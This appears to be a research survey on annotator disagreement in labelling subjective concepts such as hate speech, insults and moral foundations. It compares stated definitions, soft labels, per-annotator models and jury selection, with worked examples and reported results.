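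Written definitions of hate speech share a common core but differ beyond it. *xList-Hate* (2026) compares definitions from international organisations and online platforms, and finds that all of them require hostile content aimed at a protected group. It then breaks hate speech into narrower questions, such as whether the writer endorses a hateful message or only quotes it. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) notes that legal definitions vary between jurisdictions and that the same label can have different meanings in different datasets, so a developer who relies on a culture to settle what counts as hate has to specify which one.

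### One stated meaning

Developers of readable models have a practical reason to settle on one meaning for each concept. Suppose a toxicity model defines an insult as a demeaning remark about a person, except where the target is clearly in on the joke. A moderator who lowers the "zinger" comment's insult score to 0 can cite the exception instead of relying on their own reaction, and a colleague can check whether it applies. Without a stated meaning, two moderators could set the score to 0 and 1, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Röttger and colleagues add that outsiders can examine and challenge a written rule, but not the unstated standards of ten anonymous crowd workers.

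Perspectivists, who want to keep annotators' differing labels as information, reply that a rule also encodes someone's view. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that some items have no single true label. Dutta and colleagues see the "zinger" comment the same way. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues also warn against confusing statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but may know more about the community concerned than the others do, in which case the average may reflect prejudice. Röttger and colleagues concede that someone has to choose which belief the guidelines express, and that the choice may ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part in it.

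The evidence supports the perspectivists on this point. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts. For instance, one definition of a protest excludes labour strikes, while another includes them. Changing the definition altered 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, depending on the model and concept, while paraphrasing a definition altered 1.4% to 22.2%. Changing the definition had the larger effect for every concept and model.

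The 61.0% figure is for fake news, and it overstates the effect because the texts were single sentences that lacked facts needed to apply the definitions. Hate speech was the concept least sensitive to the choice of definition. But Mamaev and colleagues drew the hate speech texts at random from Civil Comments, where most comments are harmless under any definition, so labels could still differ widely on the few contested comments despite the low overall figure. The annotators were also language models, and people might follow a definition less closely.

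None of this favours a majority vote over a rule, since a vote reflects the views of whoever was on the panel. People can read a rule, but that helps little if the labels don't follow it. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) gave hate-speech classifiers a written version of each dataset's criteria. This changed up to 28% of their predictions, but significant gains in agreement with the dataset's labels were as common as significant losses. A developer who adds a definition to existing labels therefore cannot assume that the labels follow it.

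The wording of the question can also affect the labels. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it matched the description. Similarly, annotators using the same written definition of a concept could give different labels if some were asked "Does this comment demean a person?" and others "Does this comment break our rule against insults?"

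Berlin and Swanda's results raise another problem for readable models. A moderator who corrects a concept's score has to apply the concept's definition. If that definition is 300 lines long, the moderator is likely to fall back on personal judgment, as the annotators did, even if the definition gives the concept one stated meaning. The practical argument is therefore strongest for narrow concepts with short rules, such as "quotes someone else's slur" or "makes a generalisation about women".

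A stricter definition works badly for beauty. A developer could define a beautiful photograph as one with strong contrast and a symmetrical composition, and trained annotators would probably agree on which photographs qualified. But the resulting concept would measure contrast and symmetry, so "contrast and symmetry" would be a clearer name for it than "beauty".

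## The case for soft labels

A developer who wants a concept to mean "beauty" rather than "contrast and symmetry" can train the model on the distribution of annotators' votes instead of a single label. The "zinger" comment has a soft label of 0.6 for toxicity, so a good model outputs 0.6 for it.

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) made an early case for soft labels using medical text. Crowd workers were asked which relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence said that when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT to fight the insects that spread typhus. Workers disagreed about how it related antibiotics to typhus, because it implies but does not state that antibiotics treat the disease. They all agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is a signal about the sentence. They also objected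 to detailed guidelines, which they found raise agreement without raising quality.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) used the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) take the boldest version of this position in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of a hidden true label.

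### Why the model learns 0.6

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the answers people chose. For a comment with a soft label of 0.6 and a model that outputs q, it is

loss = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q). Setting it to zero gives 0.4q = 0.6(1 − q), so q = 0.6. The curve bends upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is its only minimum. With a majority label of 1, the loss is −ln(q), which keeps falling as q approaches 1.

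| Model's output | Loss with a soft label of 0.6 | Loss with a majority label of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

A developer can get the same effect by training the model on ten copies of the comment, six labelled 1 and four labelled 0, because the ten losses add up to ten times the soft-label loss. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports that soft labels and separate copies both beat more complex methods in a large 2025 comparison.

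### Turning votes into a soft label

The obvious soft label is the share of votes, so a three-to-two split gives the majority label 0.60. Some researchers instead apply a softmax to the vote counts, raising e to the power of each count and dividing each result by their sum. The same split then gives e³ / (e³ + e²), or 0.73.

| Votes for and against "insult" | Share | Softmax of the counts |
|---|---|---|
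| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 3 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With two possible answers, the softmax depends only on the difference between their vote counts, so doubling a panel changes the label even if the votes split in the same proportion. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) suggest softmax labels for small panels of less accurate annotators and vote shares for large panels of accurate ones. One advantage of softmax labels is that they treat three unanimous votes as less than certain. But a concept score trained on them no longer estimates the share of people who would apply the concept.

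### Comparing a model with its annotators

Accuracy cannot show whether a model has learned the distribution, because outputs of 0.6 and 0.99 both count as "insult". Uma and colleagues therefore also compare the model's probabilities with the annotators'. If annotators split 0.6 to 0.4 and a model outputs 0.9 to 0.1, the cross-entropy is 0.984, as in the table above. A perfect match would score 0.673, not 0, so cross-entropy is hard to interpret on its own. Subtracting that minimum leaves 0.311, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match but has no upper limit.

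Jensen-Shannon divergence has both limits. One first averages the two distributions, which gives 0.75 to 0.25, and then averages the KL divergences of each from that midpoint:

annotators: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.054

model: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.072

The result is 0.063, where 0 is a perfect match and 0.693 means that the two distributions have no answer in common. (With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1 and the result is 0.091.)

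All of these measure how well a model reproduces opinion. *Instance-Level Costs* points out that this is different from making good decisions. A moderator who sees an accurate prediction of 0.6 still has to decide whether to delete the comment.

### Results

Uma and colleagues found that models trained on soft labels were more accurate than models trained on majority votes on all six datasets they tested. The gain ranged from 0.2 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another to 4.4 points on classifying photographs of places. For tagging parts of speech, though, training on expert labels gave 89.1% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for soft labels. None of the six tasks was subjective in the way that offensiveness is, so this is indirect evidence for concepts like "insult".

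Singh and colleagues tested soft labels on politeness ratings, which are closer to this report's subject. Accuracy stayed at 52.0%, and the KL divergence from annotators fell by 16%. On sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% and the divergence fell by 13%. On ambiguous pictures, the divergence fell by 32% and accuracy did not change significantly. The paper gives 32% as the average for all three datasets, but its own results average about 20%. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) also used images and found signs that soft labels help more when a dataset is more ambiguous.

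Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test in *Perspectives in Play*. They trained two language models, RoBERTa and BERT, to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab, abuse in conversations with chatbots, irony in short social media posts, and stance in news search results on controversial topics. The table gives the models' macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and weight rare and common classes equally.

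| Task | RoBERTa, majority vote | RoBERTa, soft labels | BERT, majority vote | BERT, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 48.6 | 72.3 | 47.8 | 71.0 |
| Abuse | 61.2 | 49.0 | 45.1 | 57.7 |
| Irony | 66.8 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| Stance | 45.6 | 61.1 | 39.2 | 45.2 |

Soft labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the largest gains are partly due to a weak baseline. With majority votes, BERT scored 47.8 on the Gab posts, exactly what a model would score by calling every post harmless. Its 45.1 for abuse is also what a model would score by giving every text the same label. Muscato and colleagues also excluded texts without a majority label, where soft labels should matter most.

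Soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on all four tasks. For BERT on irony, Jensen-Shannon divergence fell from 0.548 to 0.095. But Muscato and colleagues made their soft labels with a softmax, so the models were matching transformed votes rather than vote shares. The baseline divergence of 0.694 for BERT on hate speech also looks wrong, because BERT trained on majority votes classified the Gab posts as harmless with about 95% confidence on average, and most annotators found most of them harmless too.

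*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studied arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about implicit arguments, and a majority vote often labeled these "none". With soft labels, the share of implicit cases that the model found rose from 0.608 to 0.706. The models being compared also had different training objectives, so the paper does not attribute the whole gain to the annotators' disagreement.

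### Predicting disagreement directly

If text contains clues to how much annotators will disagree, a model could learn to flag contested items. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, using arguments that annotators had labelled with the human values behind them. One argument was that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator might connect this with equal opportunity, and another with achievement and personal security.

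They selected the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. For each of the eight most common values, they trained a classifier to predict whether these four would disagree. The classifiers' average F1 score was 0.70 with BERT and 0.80 with the larger model Llama, against 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each annotator's labels and then checking whether the predictions differed scored only 0.25 to 0.36.

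The comparison was uneven because Homayounirad and colleagues could balance the training data with paraphrased examples only for the direct method. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, had more success with annotator-specific predictions, which tracked disagreement better than standard uncertainty estimates. Homayounirad and colleagues also concede that some of the disagreement they predict may be annotation noise. A classifier can learn which arguments confuse careless annotators as well as which ones careful annotators disagree about.

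A chatbot-style model can instead write out its confidence. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained language models to give a label, an explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. They first fine-tuned the models on examples, then used reinforcement learning with one reward for good explanations and another for confidence close to the annotators' vote share. If 60% of annotators call a post offensive and the model answers "offensive" with confidence 0.9, it is off by 0.3 and the second reward is 0.7. If it answers "not offensive" with confidence 0.55, that implies 45% find the post offensive, so it is off by only 0.15 and the reward is 0.85, even though it chose the minority's label.

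Compared with fine-tuning on majority labels alone, Qwen-3's accuracy on offensive posts rose from 81.7% to 83.6%, and its average error in vote share fell from 0.196 to 0.160. On sarcasm, the error fell from 0.216 to 0.146. Most of both improvements came from adding explanations and vote-based confidence to the fine-tuning examples, before any reinforcement learning.

### How many votes a distribution needs

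Five annotators labelled each of those offensive posts, which is too few to measure a distribution well. If a share p of the population would say "insult", the share in a random panel of n people has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6:

| Panel size | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

If a comment divides the public 60 to 40, about 28% of three-person panels would be unanimous and give it a soft label of 0 or 1. Small panels also distort evaluation. A model that always predicted the true share of 0.6 would still differ from the shares in five-person panels by 0.17 on average, so part of the error that Lu and colleagues measured is probably noise that no model could predict. Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 workers per sentence to get a stable pattern of answers, and expected the number to vary by subject.

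Defenders of soft labels have a good reply when it comes to training. Panels of three give inaccurate soft labels for individual comments, but over many similar comments the labels average 0.6, which is the output that minimises total loss. Majority votes from the same panels average 0.648. Soft labels from small panels are therefore noisy but unbiased, while majority votes exaggerate the larger side. This argument assumes that the model learns from similar comments together instead of memorising each label.

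Singh and colleagues add that the politeness data showed a benefit even with fewer than seven annotators per text. They attribute the shortage of votes to the habit of collecting one label per item, and want several annotators per item to be the default for contested judgments, though they accept that this costs more. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes using Bayesian inference to estimate a range of plausible values for an item's ambiguity. The same approach shows that five votes give only a rough estimate of the underlying vote share. If every share is equally likely beforehand, three votes out of five give a 95% credible interval from 0.22 to 0.88.

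### Two meanings of 0.6

The main objection to soft labels is that different kinds of disagreement can produce the same number, and collecting more votes doesn't fix this. Suppose one comment is so unclear that every reader has a 60% chance of calling it an insult. Another is clear, but 60% of readers are certain it is an insult and 40% are certain it isn't. Both get a soft label of 0.6. If the same people answered again independently, 48% of them would change their answer about the first comment and nobody would about the second.

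*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) illustrates the second case with a simulated comment on which men agree with one another, and so do women, but the two groups disagree. A moderator would want to treat the two cases differently, because reading the rest of the conversation might settle what the unclear comment meant but would not reconcile two groups with different standards.

Annotators' mistakes also affect the soft label. If one in five annotators clicks at random, an obvious threat gets a soft label of about 0.9. Plank lists separating errors from real variation as one of the field's unsolved problems.

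Defenders of soft labels can answer that a majority vote has the same flaw and also hides how close the vote was. The share of annotators who chose a label is enough for some purposes, such as deciding which comments to send to a human reviewer. Plank also urges dataset builders to publish every annotator's labels, from which anyone can calculate the soft label.

But publishing the labels does not help a moderator who sees only a concept score of 0.6. *Are we chasing ghosts?* warns that estimates of polarisation from a handful of votes are extremely noisy, so a developer could not easily recover the groups afterwards either. Asking annotators how sure they are would separate the two comments, because everyone would answer about 0.6 for the first and either near 0 or near 1 for the second. The developer would have to keep each person's answer, since averaging them into one soft label would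 make the two comments look the same again.

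## The case for modelling each annotator

A per-annotator model takes a comment and an annotator's ID and predicts that person's label. In principle, it can distinguish the two comments that share a soft label of 0.6. It should predict a probability of about 0.6 for every annotator on the unclear comment, but probabilities near 1 for some annotators and near 0 for the others on the divisive one.

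Supporters of this approach treat the annotator's identity as part of the data. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that people who design classifiers for contested questions usually need to know how many annotators disagree, who they are and why they disagree. A soft label leaves out the last two.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also argue that majority voting can produce contradictory labels even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose Ana and Dev always find a certain phrase offensive, while Ben and Cleo never do. Ana, Dev and Ben label one comment containing the phrase, and Ana, Ben and Cleo label another. The majority labels the first comment offensive and the second harmless. A model that learns each person's labels separately avoids this contradiction.

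### Three designs

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three designs based on BERT, which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers:

- The ensemble has a separate copy of BERT for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels.
- The multi-label design has one shared BERT and one output layer, which gives a probability for each annotator.
- The multi-task design has one shared BERT and a separate small output layer, or head, for each annotator.

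In the two shared designs, the loss for a text counts only the annotators who labelled it. All the annotators' labels train the shared BERT, so predictions for Ana can benefit from texts she never saw. A developer who needs one label per text can take a majority vote of the annotators' predicted labels.

The main test used 27,665 Gab posts, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three annotators per post.

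| Model | F1, majority labels | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model predicted majority labels better than the majority-vote model, which was trained on them, and took only about two minutes longer to train. The ensemble did worst on majority labels, probably because some of its copies had few labels to learn from. But without a score for the majority-vote model on individual labels, we can't tell how much knowing the annotators' identities helped to predict their answers.

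A single model trained to predict the amount of disagreement did so about as well as the per-annotator models. A developer who only wants to send contested comments to a moderator may therefore not need to model each annotator.

### Choosing whose judgments count

A developer who can predict each annotator's answer can also choose whose answers to count. In Gordon and colleagues' system, a practitioner specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly among four racial groups. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this process many times and reports the median of the averages.

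Suppose 90% of a dataset's annotators would rate a comment 1 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, while the 10% who belong to the group it mocks would rate it 3. The average rating is 1.2. A jury that gives half its seats to the mocked group would average 2.0. A platform that removes comments rated 1.5 or higher would therefore keep the comment if it used the dataset average, but remove it if it used the jury's.

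Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to choose juries for a toxicity classifier. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times the share among the annotators of a large toxicity dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The classifier's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on aggregated labels.

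Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that whoever composes the jury may not recognise which group a comment targets, or may favour jurors with views like their own. The paper's system selects the annotators automatically. One model identifies the groups that the comment may harm, and a second predicts each annotator's rating from the comment and a short description of the annotator. The system then uses the predicted ratings of annotators who belong to those groups, on the grounds that they are most affected and probably have the most relevant experience.

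This reduced the error in predicting the target group's average rating from 0.76, for a model that received only the text, to 0.59. The system's weakness is identifying the target group. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the first model named exactly the right groups for 58% and got the list at least partly right for 81%. For about one comment in five, the system would have relied on the wrong people's ratings. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that predicting a group's opinions is no substitute for including its members when collecting data. They suggest using the predictions to decide which comments to send to members of that group.

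### A worked case: moral labels

Ren and colleagues applied per-annotator modelling to the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, whose 23 annotators often disagreed. For each moral foundation, they trained a classifier to predict whether a particular annotator would say that a tweet expressed the virtue, the vice or neither ("absent").

In the simpler version, BERT and a small extra layer give the tweet three scores, which are the same for all annotators. The model then adds the annotator's bias vector, which has one number per class, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. With 23 annotators and three classes, the bias vectors add only 69 parameters to each classifier. The numbers below are invented.

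| | Virtue | Vice | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scores for the tweet | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Ana's bias | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Ben's bias | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Ana's predicted probabilities | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Ben's predicted probabilities | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

The model predicts "virtue" for Ana and "absent" for Ben. During training, a penalty keeps the average bias close to zero, so each vector describes how one person differs from the average annotator.

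Ana's bias is the same for every tweet, so if the model makes her more inclined than Ben to choose "virtue" over "absent" for one tweet, it does so for all of them. In the earlier example of scores for paintings, this bias corresponds to a rater's generosity. A bias of this kind cannot represent Ana's preference for abstract art and Ben's for figurative art.

The second version can represent such differences. It summarises each tweet in 256 numbers and gives every annotator a separate linear layer, a set of 771 parameters that turns those numbers into three scores. It could then predict that Ana is more likely than Ben to see a virtue in a tweet about the police, but less likely to see one in a tweet about immigration.

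Both versions predicted individual labels better than a BERT classifier that received only the text. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Foundation | Text only | With bias vectors | With linear layers | Gain from linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | +7.7 |
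| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | +5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | +10.2 |

Linear layers helped most with purity and authority. Ren and colleagues connect this to research finding that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer endorse authority, loyalty and purity. Loyalty fits this explanation less well, since its gain of 7.9 points was almost the same as care's 7.7.

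The ranking changed when Ren and colleagues scored the models on aggregated labels. To get one label per tweet, they averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators. The bias version did about as well as a BERT classifier trained directly on aggregated labels, but the linear version did much worse. Each annotator had labelled about a seventh of the tweets on average, so many of the 23 predictions were for tweets unlike any the annotator had seen. Ren and colleagues think these predictions added noise to the average.

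### Labelling habits and moral outlook

Ren and colleagues conclude that differences between annotators are learnable and that the biases reveal people's moral perspectives. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second.

A useful check replaced the learned biases with label frequencies. Each annotator's ratio for a class was the share of their labels in that class divided by the share of all labels in that class, so someone who chose a label twice as often as average would get a ratio of 2. The model performed about as well with these ratios as with the learned biases. Ren and colleagues argue that the two sets of numbers mostly point in the same direction but differ in size, so the learned biases must contain something more. But if that extra content doesn't improve the predictions, it is weak evidence of a moral perspective. The rise from 62.6 to 66.8 may mostly reflect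 how often each person uses each label.

An annotator who rarely chooses "purity" may think that purity has little to do with morality, may have read the instructions narrowly, or may have received tweets in which purity seldom came up.

The last possibility is serious because the corpus covers seven topics and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. If one group mostly labelled tweets about a natural disaster, its members would probably choose "care" more often than other annotators, whatever their views. The linear layers have the same weakness, since the weights meant to describe an annotator who saw only one topic may partly describe the topic. Training a model with separate weights for each topic instead of each annotator would show how much of the gain depends on the person.

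Four annotators who labelled similar tweets provide better evidence. Two of them leaned towards the vice and away from the virtue when labelling care, but on fairness one leaned towards "absent" and the other towards the virtue. A general tendency to be cautious or careless would probably have affected both foundations in the same way. Ren and colleagues couldn't check whether the biases matched the annotators' beliefs, because they had no access to the annotators' political views or answers to a moral questionnaire.

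### The ceiling on individual labels

The text-only classifier was also at a disadvantage because Ren and colleagues scored it on individual labels. Suppose ten annotators label a comment and six call it an insult. A model that receives only the text must give the same answer for all ten, so it can match at most six of them, while a per-annotator model can match all ten.

| Model | Majority label | Individual labels matched | Predicted share saying "insult" |
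|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, outputs 0.99 | correct | 6 of 10 | 0.99 |
| Text only, outputs 0.6 | correct | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Per-annotator, every prediction right | correct | 10 of 10 | 0.60 |

All three models look equally good on the majority label. The soft-label model in the second row has an advantage over the model in the first row only on the predicted share, and it differs from the per-annotator model only on the individual labels.

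A text-only model's accuracy on a dataset's individual labels cannot exceed the average share of annotators who chose the majority label. If three people label each comment, and half the comments are unanimous while the other half split two to one, the maximum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667, or about 83%. A per-annotator model that scored 88% would have used information about the annotators, but its higher accuracy would not show that it interpreted the comments better.

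The accuracy of per-annotator models is also limited, because people do not always repeat their own answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. For yes-or-no labels, even a perfect model would correctly predict at most 75% to 85% of individual labels at that rate. The limit is 75% if people answer half the items at random and the rest consistently, and 85% if they are equally likely to depart from their usual answer on every item.

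In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) scored both kinds of model on several tasks. 164 crowd workers had chosen a phrase to connect two sentences, showing whether they saw the second as a cause, a contrast or something else. Each pair of sentences had ten labels, which Yung and colleagues sorted into either 5 broad classes or 17 narrow ones. Their best per-annotator model represented each worker by an embedding, a learned list of numbers that the model combines with the text.

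| Test | Soft labels | Annotator embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels, 5 classes (accuracy) | 46% | 84% |
| Individual labels, 17 classes (accuracy) | 29% | 44% |
| Distribution, 5 classes (Jensen-Shannon divergence) | 0.118 | 0.123 |
| Distribution, 17 classes (Jensen-Shannon divergence) | 0.269 | 0.450 |
| Majority label, 5 classes (accuracy) | 60% | 70% |
| Majority label, 17 classes (accuracy) | 47% | 40% |

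Each model did best on the task it was trained for, although their divergences (lower is better) were close when predicting the distribution with 5 classes. Neither model was trained to predict the majority label, and embeddings did better at this with 5 classes while soft labels did better with 17. A developer who needs to know what a particular person would say should therefore prefer a per-annotator model, while one who needs only the spread of opinion can use soft labels without tracking individuals.

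This is indirect evidence about moral or offensive labels. Yung and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous or difficult sentences rather than to values. Some workers chose "no relation" when they found a pair hard to interpret, and the model often failed to predict these choices. A model might learn settled opinions about insults more easily.

### Sparse data and new annotators

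Per-annotator models need datasets that record who gave each label, but many datasets publish only a majority label or a percentage. They also need enough labels from each person. In the GoEmotions training data, 29 of the 82 annotators gave fewer than 1,000 labels. For a rare emotion such as fear, some annotators gave no positive examples. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' multi-task model beat the majority-vote model on two of six emotions with all the annotators, and on four of six without those 29, though the scores overlapped widely.

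Separate heads also require a lot of computation when a dataset has thousands of annotators. Xu and Jurgens report that embeddings work better with large crowds and sparse labels, because all annotators share one network and differ only in their embeddings. In Yung and colleagues' experiment, the multi-task design matched only 34% of individual labels with 5 classes and 10% with 17, far fewer than the embeddings did.

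A model that learns a head or an embedding for each annotator has neither for a new person. This matters for toxicity models in daily use, because the moderators who use them will usually not have labelled the training data. One solution is to ask new people for a few labels. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a small number of labels on highly controversial texts was enough to outperform a general model. Controversial texts are a sensible choice because an answer that everyone gives doesn't help distinguish one person from another.

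Another solution is to ask annotators about themselves. Fleisig and colleagues' data contained only about 20 labels per annotator, and adding annotator IDs to the text slightly increased the error, from 0.88 to 0.92. Adding either demographic details or survey answers, such as whether the person considers toxic comments a problem, reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. The poor result for IDs may be due to the design, since Gordon and colleagues' system used IDs and demographic details on the same dataset and reached an error of 0.61.

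Modelling each annotator creates a privacy risk. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note that people who label hate speech may not want anyone to link them to a model of their biases, especially when the pool of annotators is small.

### Clustering annotators

Belay and colleagues propose modelling groups of like-minded annotators instead of individuals. They calculate how often each pair of annotators agrees beyond chance, sort the annotators into three or five clusters, and take a majority vote within each cluster. They then model each cluster as if it were one annotator. The method requires no information about the annotators beyond an anonymous ID.

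Clustering annotators helps when some of them have given few labels. In a set of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, one of eleven annotators labelled 7,982 tweets and another only 676. Belay and colleagues tested clustering on 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Multi-task models scored higher on 11 of the 15 when they modelled clusters instead of individual annotators.

However, Belay and colleagues scored every model against majority labels, so their results show that clusters help predict the majority vote, but not that they preserve minority views. The baseline trained on majority votes was also weak in some comparisons. On the Nigerian Pidgin tweets and a set of Portuguese tweets from Mozambique, it scored almost exactly what a model would get by giving every tweet the most common label.

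Clustering by agreement also requires annotators to have labelled some of the same texts. In the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, so their members' labels could not be compared directly.

### Whose labels these models predict well

One argument for per-annotator models is that they keep views a majority vote would discard. But these models predict those views less accurately than common ones. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets with yes-or-no labels or ratings. They measured how often each annotator disagreed with others on the same texts, and compared this with the error in predicting that annotator's labels.

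Annotators who disagreed more were harder to predict. When disagreement was one standard deviation higher, mean squared error was higher by 2.5% of the squared rating range. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is 250, which would raise a model's typical error from 30 points (900 when squared) to about 34.

The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference to accuracy. Yung and colleagues also found similar accuracy for workers who had given an average of about 93 labels and those who had given about 540. This seems to conflict with the GoEmotions results, but rare labels may explain the discrepancy. We can learn something about a person's standards from a few dozen labels if many are positive, but almost nothing if none are.

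Some unusual annotators are careless, and no model could predict their random clicks, so the extra error is not all a failure to represent minority views. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not separate these two sources of error. Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest that error can also depend on an annotator's demographic group, though not in a simple way. Their model's predictions were among its most accurate for non-binary annotators, with an average error below 0.66, and among its least accurate for transgender annotators, with an average error above 1.24. The high error for transgender annotators is a serious weakness in a system meant to represent the people a comment targets.

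Lowmanstone and colleagues compared annotators only with one another, so their finding does not show that majority votes would serve dissenters better than per-annotator models. They suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models could write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines might reduce the error, but partly by removing the differences of opinion that per-annotator models are meant to capture.

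## Do annotators' identity and attitudes explain the disagreement?

Whether to keep differing labels depends partly on why annotators disagree. Disagreement that follows annotators' stable traits is harder to call noise. But the claim that identity explains disagreement can mean that groups give different labels on average, that knowing someone's group helps predict that person's label, or that differences between groups account for most of the disagreement. In the invented example below, two groups of equal size judge whether a comment is an insult.

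| Group A says "insult" | Group B says "insult" | Best guess right, group unknown | Best guess right, group known | Share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 4% |
| 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the groups differ by 20 percentage points, but someone who knows an annotator's group still guesses their label wrong 40% of the time, and nearly all the variance lies within the groups. The groups in the second row also differ by 20 points, but the best guess for both is "insult", so knowing the group does not help. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members.

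### Attitudes and three kinds of post

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, studied who finds a post toxic and why. They asked annotators in the United States how offensive and how racist they found three kinds of post: anti-Black posts, posts in African American English (a set of dialects common among Black Americans), and posts with swear words. In their first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of each kind. Of these annotators, 85% were white and 13% Black, while 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. They then answered questionnaires on seven attitudes:

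- racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of racial minorities
- belief that hate speech harms its targets
- belief that offensive speech should be free from restrictions
- traditionalism
- language purism, the belief that there is one correct way to use English
- empathy
- altruism

The table shows how these attitudes and conservative politics correlated with annotators' average ratings. A dash means Sap and colleagues reported no significant correlation.

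| | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
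| Language purism | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

Conservative annotators and those with high scores for racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and posts in African American English as more racist. The first result is much stronger. Scores for racist beliefs share 33% of their variance (the squared correlation) with ratings of anti-Black posts, but less than 1% with ratings of posts in African American English.

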